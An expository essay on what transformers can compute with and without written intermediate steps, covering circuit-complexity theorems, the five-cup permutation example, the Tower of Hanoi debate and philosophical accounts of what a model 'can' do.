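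Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a method for inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. A problem is in TC⁰ if some family solves it with a depth that stays the same for every *n* and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT and majority, with any number of inputs. Sorting, multiplication, division and adding a long list of numbers are all in TC⁰. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰, which includes adding two numbers but not parity. NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of *n*, as it does when a circuit combines values in pairs.

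### One forward pass as a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Researchers usually prove such results by building a circuit that imitates the network, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A small circuit replaces each part of a layer, and the circuits for successive layers are joined end to end. The hardest part to imitate is attention, which averages numbers over many positions in the text. Majority gates can do this averaging because they can count. The network has a fixed number of layers, so the circuit has a fixed depth, and a longer input only adds gates side by side.

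The proof assumes that, for an input of *n* tokens, the network stores each number with a precision of about log *n* bits, which is enough to give every position in the input its own number. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (Chiang, 2024) showed that the limit still holds at precision far beyond practical use. Li and colleagues considered a network whose precision stays fixed as the input grows, and which rounds after every addition. It can solve only problems in AC⁰, because it has too few bits to count over a long enough input.

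Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Transformers process all the positions of a text at once, which makes it practical to train them on huge amounts of data but also limits what they can compute. Any other kind of network that can be trained at the same scale will probably have similar limits.

### What a given number of steps adds

A scratchpad gets around the limit because each written token is fed back in as input, so the network can apply all its layers again to what it has already worked out. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with *T* written steps can simulate any circuit with *T* gates, whatever the circuit's depth. Each token it writes is the output of one gate, which it computes by looking up the gate's two inputs in the text and combining them.

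How much a scratchpad adds depends on how its length grows with the input. This table combines the results of Li and colleagues with those of Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What transformers can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Follow any machine with a fixed number of internal states as it reads the input |
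| About *n*² | Decide whether a network of one-way routes connects two points |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

The second row holds because a circuit can try every possible scratchpad in parallel. A model that can write only two different tokens and takes ten steps has just 1,024 possible scratchpads. The circuit can use one copy of itself for each and keep the copy in which every token is the one the model would have written. In general, log₂ *n* steps allow *n* different scratchpads, so the circuit gets wider but hardly any deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help.

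The bottom three rows describe what some transformer can do, and the constructions behind them are idealised. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, use attention that spreads exactly evenly over the positions it selects, and a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers between layers. These results don't imply that training would produce the right weights.

### The unproved assumptions

Computer scientists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, but nobody has proved that P contains any problem outside TC⁰, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list this as an open question. If TC⁰ and P are the same, a wide enough transformer of fixed depth could do everything in the last row of the table in one pass, because Li and colleagues also showed that such transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰.

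Almost everyone in the field believes that the classes differ, and the claims that particular problems need written steps depend on versions of this assumption. The claim about machines with a fixed number of states depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹. The claims about one-way routes and the hardest problems in P depend on weaker assumptions, that TC⁰ is smaller than certain classes that contain NC¹.

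In a single pass, a transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision can compute only functions in AC⁰, and parity is provably outside AC⁰, with no conjecture needed. No such transformer can therefore solve parity at every length without intermediate steps. He and colleagues cite a stronger theorem, which shows that AC⁰ circuits do scarcely better than chance on the parity of long random rows of bits. If precision grows as log *n*, a transformer can solve parity in one pass. He and colleagues also trained small transformers with the running answer as a target at every position, and in 15 of 18 runs the models learned parity without written steps, on rows of up to 256 bits.

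### Five cups and a clock

The standard example of a problem that seems to need steps even at the higher precision involves rearranging objects. Five cups in a row, labelled A to E, can be rearranged in 120 ways, and 60 of these amount to an even number of swaps. Those 60 rearrangements form a group called A₅, which means that doing any two of them in succession gives a rearrangement in the same set, and each one can be undone by a rearrangement in the set.

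Let *p* be the move that takes the first cup and puts it in third place, and *q* the move that takes the third cup and puts it in fifth place. The other cups shift left to fill the gap. Given the list *p*, *q*, *p*, *q*, a model with a scratchpad can write the order of the cups after each move:

$$\mathrm{ABCDE} \xrightarrow{p} \mathrm{BCADE} \xrightarrow{q} \mathrm{BCDEA} \xrightarrow{p} \mathrm{CDBEA} \xrightarrow{q} \mathrm{CDEAB}$$

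Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next move, so every step is easy. This is called a running product, and it works for a list of any length.

By comparison, a circuit can add numbers modulo 60 with the same depth however long the list is. Addition modulo 60 works like a clock that returns to 0 after 59. For example, 47, 35, 52 and 20 add up to 154, which is 34 modulo 60. This group also has 60 elements, and a running total would solve the problem too. But the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so the circuit can count how often each of the 60 numbers occurs and work out the total from the counts.

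Counting how often each move occurs isn't enough to track the cups, because the list *p*, *p*, *q*, *q* contains the same moves as before, equally often, but ends in CAEBD instead of CDEAB. A circuit of fixed depth can still handle some groups in which order matters, such as A₄ × Z₅, which pairs the even rearrangements of four cups with a five-hour clock. This group breaks down into parts in which order doesn't matter, so a circuit can handle it in a fixed number of rounds of counting. A₅ doesn't break down this way, and in the 1980s David Barrington proved that multiplying a list of its elements is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can multiply such lists of every length in one pass.

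However, the depth needed grows only slowly with the number of moves. A network can work out the combined effect of moves 1 and 2, of moves 3 and 4, and so on in parallel, then keep combining the results in pairs. A list of 128 moves takes seven rounds. So even this standard example of a problem that can't be done in parallel doesn't need a separate layer for every move.

### The ceiling of a task

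The results of Li and colleagues and of Merrill and Sabharwal concern whether a transformer can be right on every input. A model might fail that test and still be right 99% of the time. He and colleagues therefore define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any circuit of a given depth and size can reach. If $y(x)$ is the right answer to the input $x$, and $C$ ranges over circuits with depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates, then

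$$\text{ceiling}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr_x\bigl[C(x) = y(x)\bigr].$$

The circuits may use random bits, and the probability covers these as well as the choice of input. He and colleagues then distinguish three degrees of seriality, which concern what happens when the inputs get long enough:

| Degree | What no circuit of fixed depth can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently serial | Get every input right | A₅, even when nearly all lists have at most three moves that change anything |
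| Average-case serial | Get above some accuracy short of 100% | All 120 rearrangements of five cups |
| Maximally serial | Do noticeably better than guessing | A₅ with random moves |

In the first example, a circuit can pick out the three moves that matter and combine them, so it is almost always right even though the task is strictly serial. In the second, a circuit can count the moves that amount to an odd number of swaps to find whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even. This leaves 60 of the 120 candidates, so the highest possible accuracy is 1/60, compared with 1/120 for blind guessing.

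### Why erasing the steps brings a model down to the ceiling

The main theorem of He and colleagues, which they call Necessity, covers any transformer, however it was trained. If a model writes a scratchpad and an experimenter replaces it with something that doesn't depend on its contents, such as filler or a copy of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed the task's ceiling.

Replacing the scratchpad discards the work of every pass the model ran to write it, even if there were a thousand, so those passes have no effect on the answer. The answer comes only from a simple procedure that produces the replacement and one forward pass that takes the replacement as input. Each is a circuit of fixed depth, so the two together are as well. The ceiling is by definition the best that such a circuit can do, which completes the proof.

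On random lists from A₅, the theorem implies that the model is reduced to guessing, because there the ceiling is 1/60 plus an amount that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n*. He and colleagues take this from a 2013 theorem by Miles and Viola and give their own proof, which works by disguising the input. Let the moves be $g_1, \dots, g_n$. Choose random moves $h_0, \dots, h_n$ and replace each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1} g_i h_i$, where $h^{-1}$ undoes $h$. When we multiply the new moves together, each $h_i$ in the middle meets its own inverse and cancels. For a list of three moves:

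$$(h_0^{-1} g_1 h_1)\,(h_1^{-1} g_2 h_2)\,(h_2^{-1} g_3 h_3) = h_0^{-1}\,(g_1 g_2 g_3)\,h_3$$

Anyone who knows the first and last of the random moves can recover the original product from the disguised one. The disguised list is completely random, whatever the original was. If some circuit of fixed depth did slightly better than guessing on random lists, it could be run on many disguised copies of any given list, and the pattern of its answers would reveal the right product. The extra work needs only a fixed number of further layers, so a circuit of fixed depth would solve every list, and TC⁰ would equal NC¹. The result therefore depends on a slightly stronger form of the same conjecture as before.

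The theorem also limits what filler tokens can do. Their content is fixed in advance, so the network processes them in the same pass as the question. They add width but not depth, so they can replace a scratchpad only when the network can do the work in parallel. The same bound applies to a model trained by deleting its written steps, since it also answers in one pass. Feeding a fixed number of hidden vectors back into the network is not enough for a serial task on long inputs either. If the number of vectors grows with the input, they serve as a scratchpad.

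Running the model many times doesn't help either, if each run is short. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model is given a list of connections and has to decide which of two points is linked to a starting point. One scratchpad is enough to solve it if the scratchpad's length grows as a fixed power of the input length. A majority vote over many scratchpads of fixed length is little better than guessing, even if the number of scratchpads grows as any fixed power of the input length. A TC⁰ circuit can also count the votes, so voting adds almost no depth. The voting result assumes that some problem solvable with very little memory lies outside TC⁰.

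Mirtaheri and colleagues also give exact numbers for a simplified model of reasoning in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. If the points form two separate chains with *L* connections each, *L* − 1 look-ups are always enough, but with (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer the chance of being right is exactly one half. For chains of 20 connections, a solver is always right with 19 look-ups but does no better than chance with nine.

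Under the second theorem of He and colleagues, called Depth, no procedure of fixed depth can closely imitate the scratchpads of a model whose accuracy is well above the ceiling. On a scale from 0 to 1, the imitations must differ from the originals by at least as much as the model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling. So no training method can compress the reasoning for a long serial task into a fixed number of steps. But much of a scratchpad may be padding that a single pass could produce, and the theorem doesn't rule out compressing those parts.

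### Small transformers on the cup problem

He and colleagues tested the theory on transformers with two, four or eight layers, trained from scratch on random lists from several groups. Some models learned to write the running product after each move. On A₅ they were right every time, at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about what guessing would give (1/60, or 0.0167). After further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, models scored 0.709 to 0.804 on lists of 32 moves with their steps, and still only 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

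The match with the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models that wrote steps also fell to guessing on addition modulo 60 when the steps were erased, and there the ceiling is 100%. A model that has only learned to read its answer from the end of a scratchpad must guess once the steps are erased, whether or not the task is serial. The theorem only gives an upper limit on accuracy after erasing, and a model can fall well below it.

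Models trained to answer directly provide a better test. He and colleagues gave them the correct running product as a target at every position, so they learned from the same intermediate results as the other models but had to compute them in a single pass. On A₅ they succeeded on short lists and failed on long ones, and deeper networks lasted longer:

| Layers | Direct answers on A₅ | Moves the model could follow |
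|---|---|---|
| 2 | Collapse at length 16 | About 8 |
| 4 | Collapse at length 64 | About 30 |
| 8 | Still 0.886 correct at length 64 | About 110 |

On A₅, a network of a given depth could follow about the same number of moves however long the list was. The four-layer models were still right at length 128 on addition modulo 60, a group of the same size. This contrast is the best experimental evidence that depth is what limits direct answers on A₅.

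Li and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast with a similar design. They trained some networks to write the intermediate results and others to predict them without being able to read them back. On rearrangements of five objects, only the networks that could write did well. The others were right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. On addition modulo 7, even shallow networks handled lists of reasonable length without writing intermediate results.

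Other results show that training often misses a solution that exists. The direct models trained by He and colleagues got only a quarter of the answers right on A₄ × Z₅ at length 128, although 100% is possible. They had learned the part of the answer that simple counting gives, which narrows it to four candidates, and guessed among those. Models trained on final answers alone did no better than guessing on any of the groups, even when adding eight numbers modulo 60.

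The same problem affects an experiment on shorter scratchpads. He and his colleagues trained four-layer models to write only some of the running products, such as every second or every fourth. These models did no better than guessing, and only those that wrote every product succeeded. The researchers conclude that a scratchpad helps only when its length grows with the input. But a scratchpad with half as many steps also grows with the input, and each step would have to combine only two moves. A four-layer network can learn to follow about 30, so the architecture can't be the reason that model failed.

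A transformer can at least learn the solution that uses every step. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* for a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the usual method, on tasks that include rearranging five objects. Earlier proofs of this kind had covered only tasks in TC⁰, such as parity. The trained network can handle lists of rearrangements only up to a fixed multiple of the length it was trained on. Training it again on its own written solutions can double the length it can handle at each stage.

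### From growing inputs to a single problem

None of these theorems rules out a direct answer to any one problem, because each limit holds only for "sufficiently long" inputs, and how long that is depends on the network's depth and size. Nobody has calculated that length for an actual language model.

For inputs of a single length, a large enough circuit can store all the answers. This is why He and colleagues have to fix the depth and the size before they define the ceiling; otherwise the ceiling would be 100% for every task. For example, there are about 13 million lists of four moves from A₅, so a table with that many entries could hold every answer. A network doesn't need such a table, because a few extra layers let it follow many more moves.

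An experiment on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters shows how far practice can fall short of what is possible. He and colleagues described the cup problem as an object that turns from one named orientation to another. The prompt listed the rotations and stated where each one leads from every orientation. They set the same puzzle for the two groups that aren't serial, with the same names and only the table of results changed. Here is the accuracy of Qwen3-32B with its scratchpad, of at most 2,048 tokens, and with filler in its place:

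| Rotations | A₅: steps / filler | A₄ × Z₅: steps / filler | Modulo 60: steps / filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.60 / 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.37 / 0.02 | 0.45 / 0.03 | 0.32 / 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

Without intermediate steps, Qwen3 was close to guessing even on four rotations. Closing the scratchpad before the model had written anything gave the same result on A₅. Yet a two-layer network trained for the task can follow about eight moves. The comparison isn't exact, because the small network had learned the results of all the moves in training, while Qwen3 had to look them up in the prompt. But a much deeper network could easily do four look-ups in a row in one pass, so the failure must come from how Qwen3 was trained or prompted, not from any limit on transformers.

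The results for the other two groups support this. He and colleagues had expected filler to do almost no harm there, because a single pass could in theory solve both puzzles, but they report that they were wrong. Qwen3 seems to have worked through all three puzzles one rotation at a time. Little pointed to another method, since the orientation names hid that one of the puzzles was ordinary addition.

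Theory doesn't explain why accuracy falls from the top of the table to the bottom either. He et al. link the drop on A₅ to their Depth theorem, but 2,048 tokens are plenty to write down 16 orientations. The model probably made mistakes in its look-ups or used up its tokens on something else.

Multiplication lies in TC⁰, so no theorem of this kind implies that a transformer needs intermediate steps for it at any length. Most current models still fail to multiply five-digit numbers unless they write out the working, but much smaller networks have learned to answer directly after special training. So when a model can't answer directly, the task may require serial steps, or the model may not have learned a parallel method that exists.

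Nobody knows how accurate a transformer could be without intermediate steps on the problems that people usually give to language models. He et al. acknowledge this for MATH-500 and AIME, where open models lost much of their accuracy when their steps were erased. It isn't even clear what the limit would be for a fixed set of problems, since a circuit that stored the 500 answers to MATH-500 would get them all right. To apply the theorems, someone would first have to describe an infinite family of longer and longer problems that includes these, and then prove that no circuit of fixed depth can solve the whole family. Researchers have done this for rearranging cups and finding routes through networks, but not for competition mathematics.

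## Does needing to write out the steps mean being unable to do the task?

Many adults can multiply 4,729 by 3,816 on paper but not in their heads. We still say they can multiply, because they know a method that works for numbers of any length and use the paper to keep track of the partial products. The same could be said of a language model that gets such a product right only after writing out the steps. Theorems about single forward passes don't settle whether it can multiply, because they describe what a transformer can do under one restriction. Whether that restriction should count depends on what someone means by "can".

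### Which facts are held fixed

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis examined the word "can" to work out whether a time traveller could kill his own grandfather. On his account, something can happen if it is compatible with the relevant facts, and context determines which facts are relevant. An ape can't speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his own larynx and nervous system, but not relative to the fact that he had never learned it. Both statements are true, and they cause confusion only when someone switches from one to the other in the middle of an argument.

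Whether a model can do a task likewise depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold only its 12-layer design fixed, GPT-2 Small can multiply nine-digit numbers directly, because Deng and colleagues found weights that do it. It can't with the weights it gets from ordinary training on answers. The design is like the larynx that makes a person physically able to speak Finnish, and the right training is like the Finnish lessons the person never had.

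| Facts held fixed | What "it can't" then means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The network's design, one forward pass | No weights would work | Long lists of moves for five cups, if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ |
| These weights, no written steps | No prompt brings out a reliable direct answer | Five-digit products, as far as anyone knows, for most current models |
| These weights, no written steps, this prompt | The model failed this test | Qwen3.5-397B on four-digit products without examples |
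| These weights, with written steps | The model fails even with a scratchpad | Qwen3-32B on nearly all puzzles with 16 rotations |

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that compatibility is too easy to achieve. As a matter of logic, someone who has never learned Finnish might still utter a perfect Finnish sentence. The objection matters for language models because they give every possible token some probability, so any model has a tiny chance of writing any correct answer. If compatibility alone were enough for ability, every model could answer every question, so ability must also require some reliability.

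Lewis proposed a different account in notes published after his death, which Garrett also discusses. On this account, a person is able to do something if no obstacle prevents it, and an obstacle is a cause of failure that wouldn't go away if things were slightly different. By this standard, the format of the question was hardly an obstacle for Qwen3.5-397B, because ten examples in the prompt removed the problem. A network of fixed depth that has to track a very long list of cup moves without writing does face an obstacle, because no change of prompt will help. Garrett points out that this account has gaps too, since nobody can sit and stand at the same time, yet no obstacle causes the failure.

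Another critic, James Van Cleve, objected that if every "can" is relative to some facts, there is no answer to whether a man menaced by a crocodile can escape. With language models, which facts matter usually depends on why someone is asking. Someone who wants two numbers multiplied will let the model write, and so should judge it with its scratchpad. The model should be judged without one if the aim is to learn what it could work out without leaving a trace for a monitor.

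### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence and performance in language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes competence as an underlying capacity and performance as how that capacity shows itself on a particular occasion and under particular constraints. A speaker may lose track of a long sentence and still know the grammar. Similarly, writing out a multiplication reduces how much a person has to remember but doesn't teach them how to multiply, so a correct product on paper is evidence of a competence they already had.

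The same argument applies when a model writes its own scratchpad in response to a question alone, because the text gives the model storage and more forward passes but no outside information. The argument is weaker when the prompt contains worked examples, because those might supply the method.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines, asking when a difference in behaviour reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is superficial. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the common mistake of assuming that a model which fails a test must lack the competence the test was meant to measure. A nervous student may fail an exam on material she knows. Similarly, a model that handles grammar correctly may fail to state whether a sentence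 is grammatical, because giving an explicit verdict is an additional task. Hu and Frank (2024) make the same point about smaller models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

*Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a false-belief test, which asks what someone with a mistaken belief will do. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may not answer in the required form, but it may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

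A ban on writing can be an extra demand of this kind. If an experimenter wants to know whether a model has learned to multiply, the ban also tests how much the model can hold in its activations. The ban is necessary, though, if the experimenter wants to know what the model can compute without writing.

This reasoning can also excuse too much, since anyone can blame any failure on some constraint on performance. The excuse is worth taking seriously only if removing the constraint eliminates or reduces the failure. In multiplication, it often does: models tend to make fewer errors when they can use a scratchpad.

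The opposite mistake is to demand more of a model than of a person. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this could happen in grammar tests if researchers overlook people's slips but expect near-perfect accuracy from a network. The same double standard is possible in arithmetic if researchers take a model's mistake in a long multiplication as proof that it can't multiply, since a person who makes the same mistake still knows how.

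### One forward pass, or the model with its text?

Whether a model can do a task also depends on what counts as the model, because a network together with the text it writes can probably solve problems that a single forward pass can't.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up the address of a museum in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it should count as part of his mind. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a tool doesn't become part of a thinking process just because the process depends on it.

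A scratchpad is in one respect a better candidate than Otto's notebook for being part of a mind, because the network writes every word of it while working on the question and reads it back in every later pass. But whether a model with a scratchpad can multiply doesn't depend on who is right about Otto, since Adams and Aizawa can deny that paper is part of anyone's mind and still agree that a person with paper can multiply.

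A single pass is also an odd standard for everyday abilities, because it produces only one token. By that standard, no model could write a sentence, and few could give an eight-digit product. It is the right standard for proving a theorem about network depth or asking how much reasoning a monitor might miss.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a different distinction in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models write up to 64,000 tokens to solve puzzles, but did not let them use a program to carry out the steps. They compare a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The distinction is reasonable because integration software supplies the method as well as doing the work, while a blank scratchpad does neither.

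### Room, procedure, or neither

A model that fails to answer directly may have a general procedure and need only room to write out the steps. It may also need someone to supply the procedure, or it may fail even with both. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by first giving the model room to write and then adding the procedure.

| Situation | Direct answer | With room to write | With room and the procedure |
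|---|---|---|---|
| Needs only room | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Needs the procedure too | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Fails even with both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

To show that a model needs only room to write out its steps, the prompt has to leave out worked solutions, and the problems have to be new and increasingly long so that the model can't rely on memory or a narrow trick. Many older experiments didn't separate the effect of having room to write from the effect of being shown a procedure. When Nye and colleagues added worked steps to the examples for polynomials, accuracy more than doubled, but the examples both showed the model how to do the task and prompted it to write. A third condition, with room to write but no worked examples, would have shown which helped.

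Supplying a procedure can help even when the model already has one. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply 7,869 by numbers of various lengths. One prompt told it to turn each number into a polynomial first, so that 7,869 becomes $7x^3 + 8x^2 + 6x + 9$. The powers of $x$ label each digit with its place, which makes the right digit easier to find. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary one. Flash could already multiply without this prompt, so the gain came from a better way of laying out the work. An improvement in the last column of the table therefore shows that the model lacked a procedure only if it mostly failed when given room to work but no procedure.

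### The Tower of Hanoi with the method supplied

Shojaee and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that models can fail even with both. They tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of discs has to move from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves.

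Shojaee and colleagues compared the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with thinking) and DeepSeek-R1 with their ordinary counterparts on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the hardest. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight discs. Near that point they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

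The researchers then put the algorithm into the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of discs. The result was the same for Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap sides along a line. Shojaee and colleagues reasoned that following a method should take much less work than finding one, and concluded that the models are limited in their ability to carry out logical steps.

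Giving the models the algorithm made no difference, which can be interpreted in more than one way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the models already knew the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. If so, the prompt gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues answer that models are probably less familiar with Checker Jumping, where the algorithm didn't help either. Both groups accept that the models failed at execution, but they disagree about whether that counts as a failure to reason.

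### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argues that models gave up because the answers were too long. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, the full Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within a 64,000-token limit, but the solution for 13 discs does not fit.

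The token limit can't explain the failures at eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse happens well before the limit and suggests that models estimate the available room incorrectly. But a model that stopped for lack of room would leave a correct but incomplete list, and the models in the Apple study usually made an illegal or wrong move early, at around move 40 of the 255 for eight discs. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models also wrote the complete solution in one go, and none of the outputs was cut off.

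*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long outputs explain the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one ended. The model still began to fail at about eight discs. It no longer had to write one long output, but it still had to get all 255 moves right, so the result doesn't show whether it lacked a method or made occasional slips. Two copies of the model working together in a dialogue did worse. They often made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, which looks more like losing the plan than slipping while carrying it out.

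Lawsen was right to object to another puzzle, River Crossing. In it, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the original study marked models wrong for not solving these cases. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the impossible cases, but point out that the models they tested also failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

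That failure seems to depend on the model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across. With a four-person boat, it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and about 200 moves. Its hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat, which have far fewer possible solutions. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is, although more steps give the model more chances to make a mistake.

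Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This tests whether a model can state the method without having to write out all 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. A correct program is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the method, and no evidence that it can follow the method for thousands of moves.

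### How small slips become a collapse

A sudden drop to zero can happen either because a method stops working or because a reliable method makes rare errors. If each move is right with probability $p$, and one error spoils the solution, the chance of solving the puzzle with $n$ discs is $p^{2^n-1}$. With $p = 0.999$, the chance is 88% for seven discs, 36% for ten and less than 2% for twelve.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this when they interpret their results. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and report abrupt drops, often of more than 50%, beyond some level of difficulty. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching and expect real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually. Yet when they describe the Tower of Hanoi, they give this same formula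 and note that it leads to a sharp collapse.

A fixed error rate doesn't fully explain the results, though. If models went wrong once in every 40 moves, as the early failures at eight discs might suggest, they would complete the 31 moves for five discs less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve. So its error rate per move must have changed with the size of the puzzle, perhaps because it had more discs to track.

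Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in a network's attention build up over a long text until they push it to a wrong token. If $c$ is the length of the task, $r$ a measure of the noise and $q$ the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong, their formula for accuracy is

$$a = \frac{\gamma\bigl(\tfrac{q}{2},\, \tfrac{q}{2rc^2}\bigr)}{\Gamma\bigl(\tfrac{q}{2}\bigr)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its incomplete form. For $q = 2$ this simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200, although the noise level $r$ stays the same throughout.

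They tested this on a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi with the discs' labels shuffled, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. The prompt gave a simple rule for finding which disc to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's number when written in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted the formula. They conclude that the collapse came from accumulated errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

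The fit makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many falling curves. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked there only when the prompt forced the model to use one specific method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, its competence is unusual, unlike that of a person who applies one method to all sums. They also kept the number of discs at ten, so their result doesn't explain why Claude failed earlier with twelve.

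Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of many five-letter words, then a list of words, and asked for the running total. Without a scratchpad, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns it had erred in more than half the runs. This was partly because errors led to more errors. When the researchers inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected. Reasoning models were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

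The number of steps a model could carry out in a single reply varied widely. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps. Its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. R1 had further training as well as room to write, so the comparison with V3 doesn't isolate the effect of the scratchpad. Still, the limit on execution can differ greatly from one generation of models to the next.

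*LEAD* (2026) offers a finer test for the Tower of Hanoi. The prompt states the best strategy, and the model writes down each move and the resulting position. A wrong move means the model failed to apply the strategy, while a right move with a wrong position means it failed to keep track of the discs. If a model rarely chooses a wrong move, that is strong evidence that it can apply the strategy, even if it can't finish a long puzzle.

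With enough support, language models can finish very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that combines several methods to solve puzzles of more than a million steps without a mistake, the length of the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs. The whole system achieved this, so the result doesn't show that any one model could do the same in a single scratchpad. It does show that a model's failure on ten discs is not evidence that every system built from such models would fail too.

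### Can imitated steps do the work?

A sceptic might object that this takes the written steps too seriously, because models that learn from worked solutions may produce text that looks like working while the answer comes from somewhere else. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to terms such as "reasoning trace" in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, because the terms imply that the text resembles the steps a person would take and shows users how the model thinks. They consider this dangerous because it misleads people about how to use the models and leads to questionable research.

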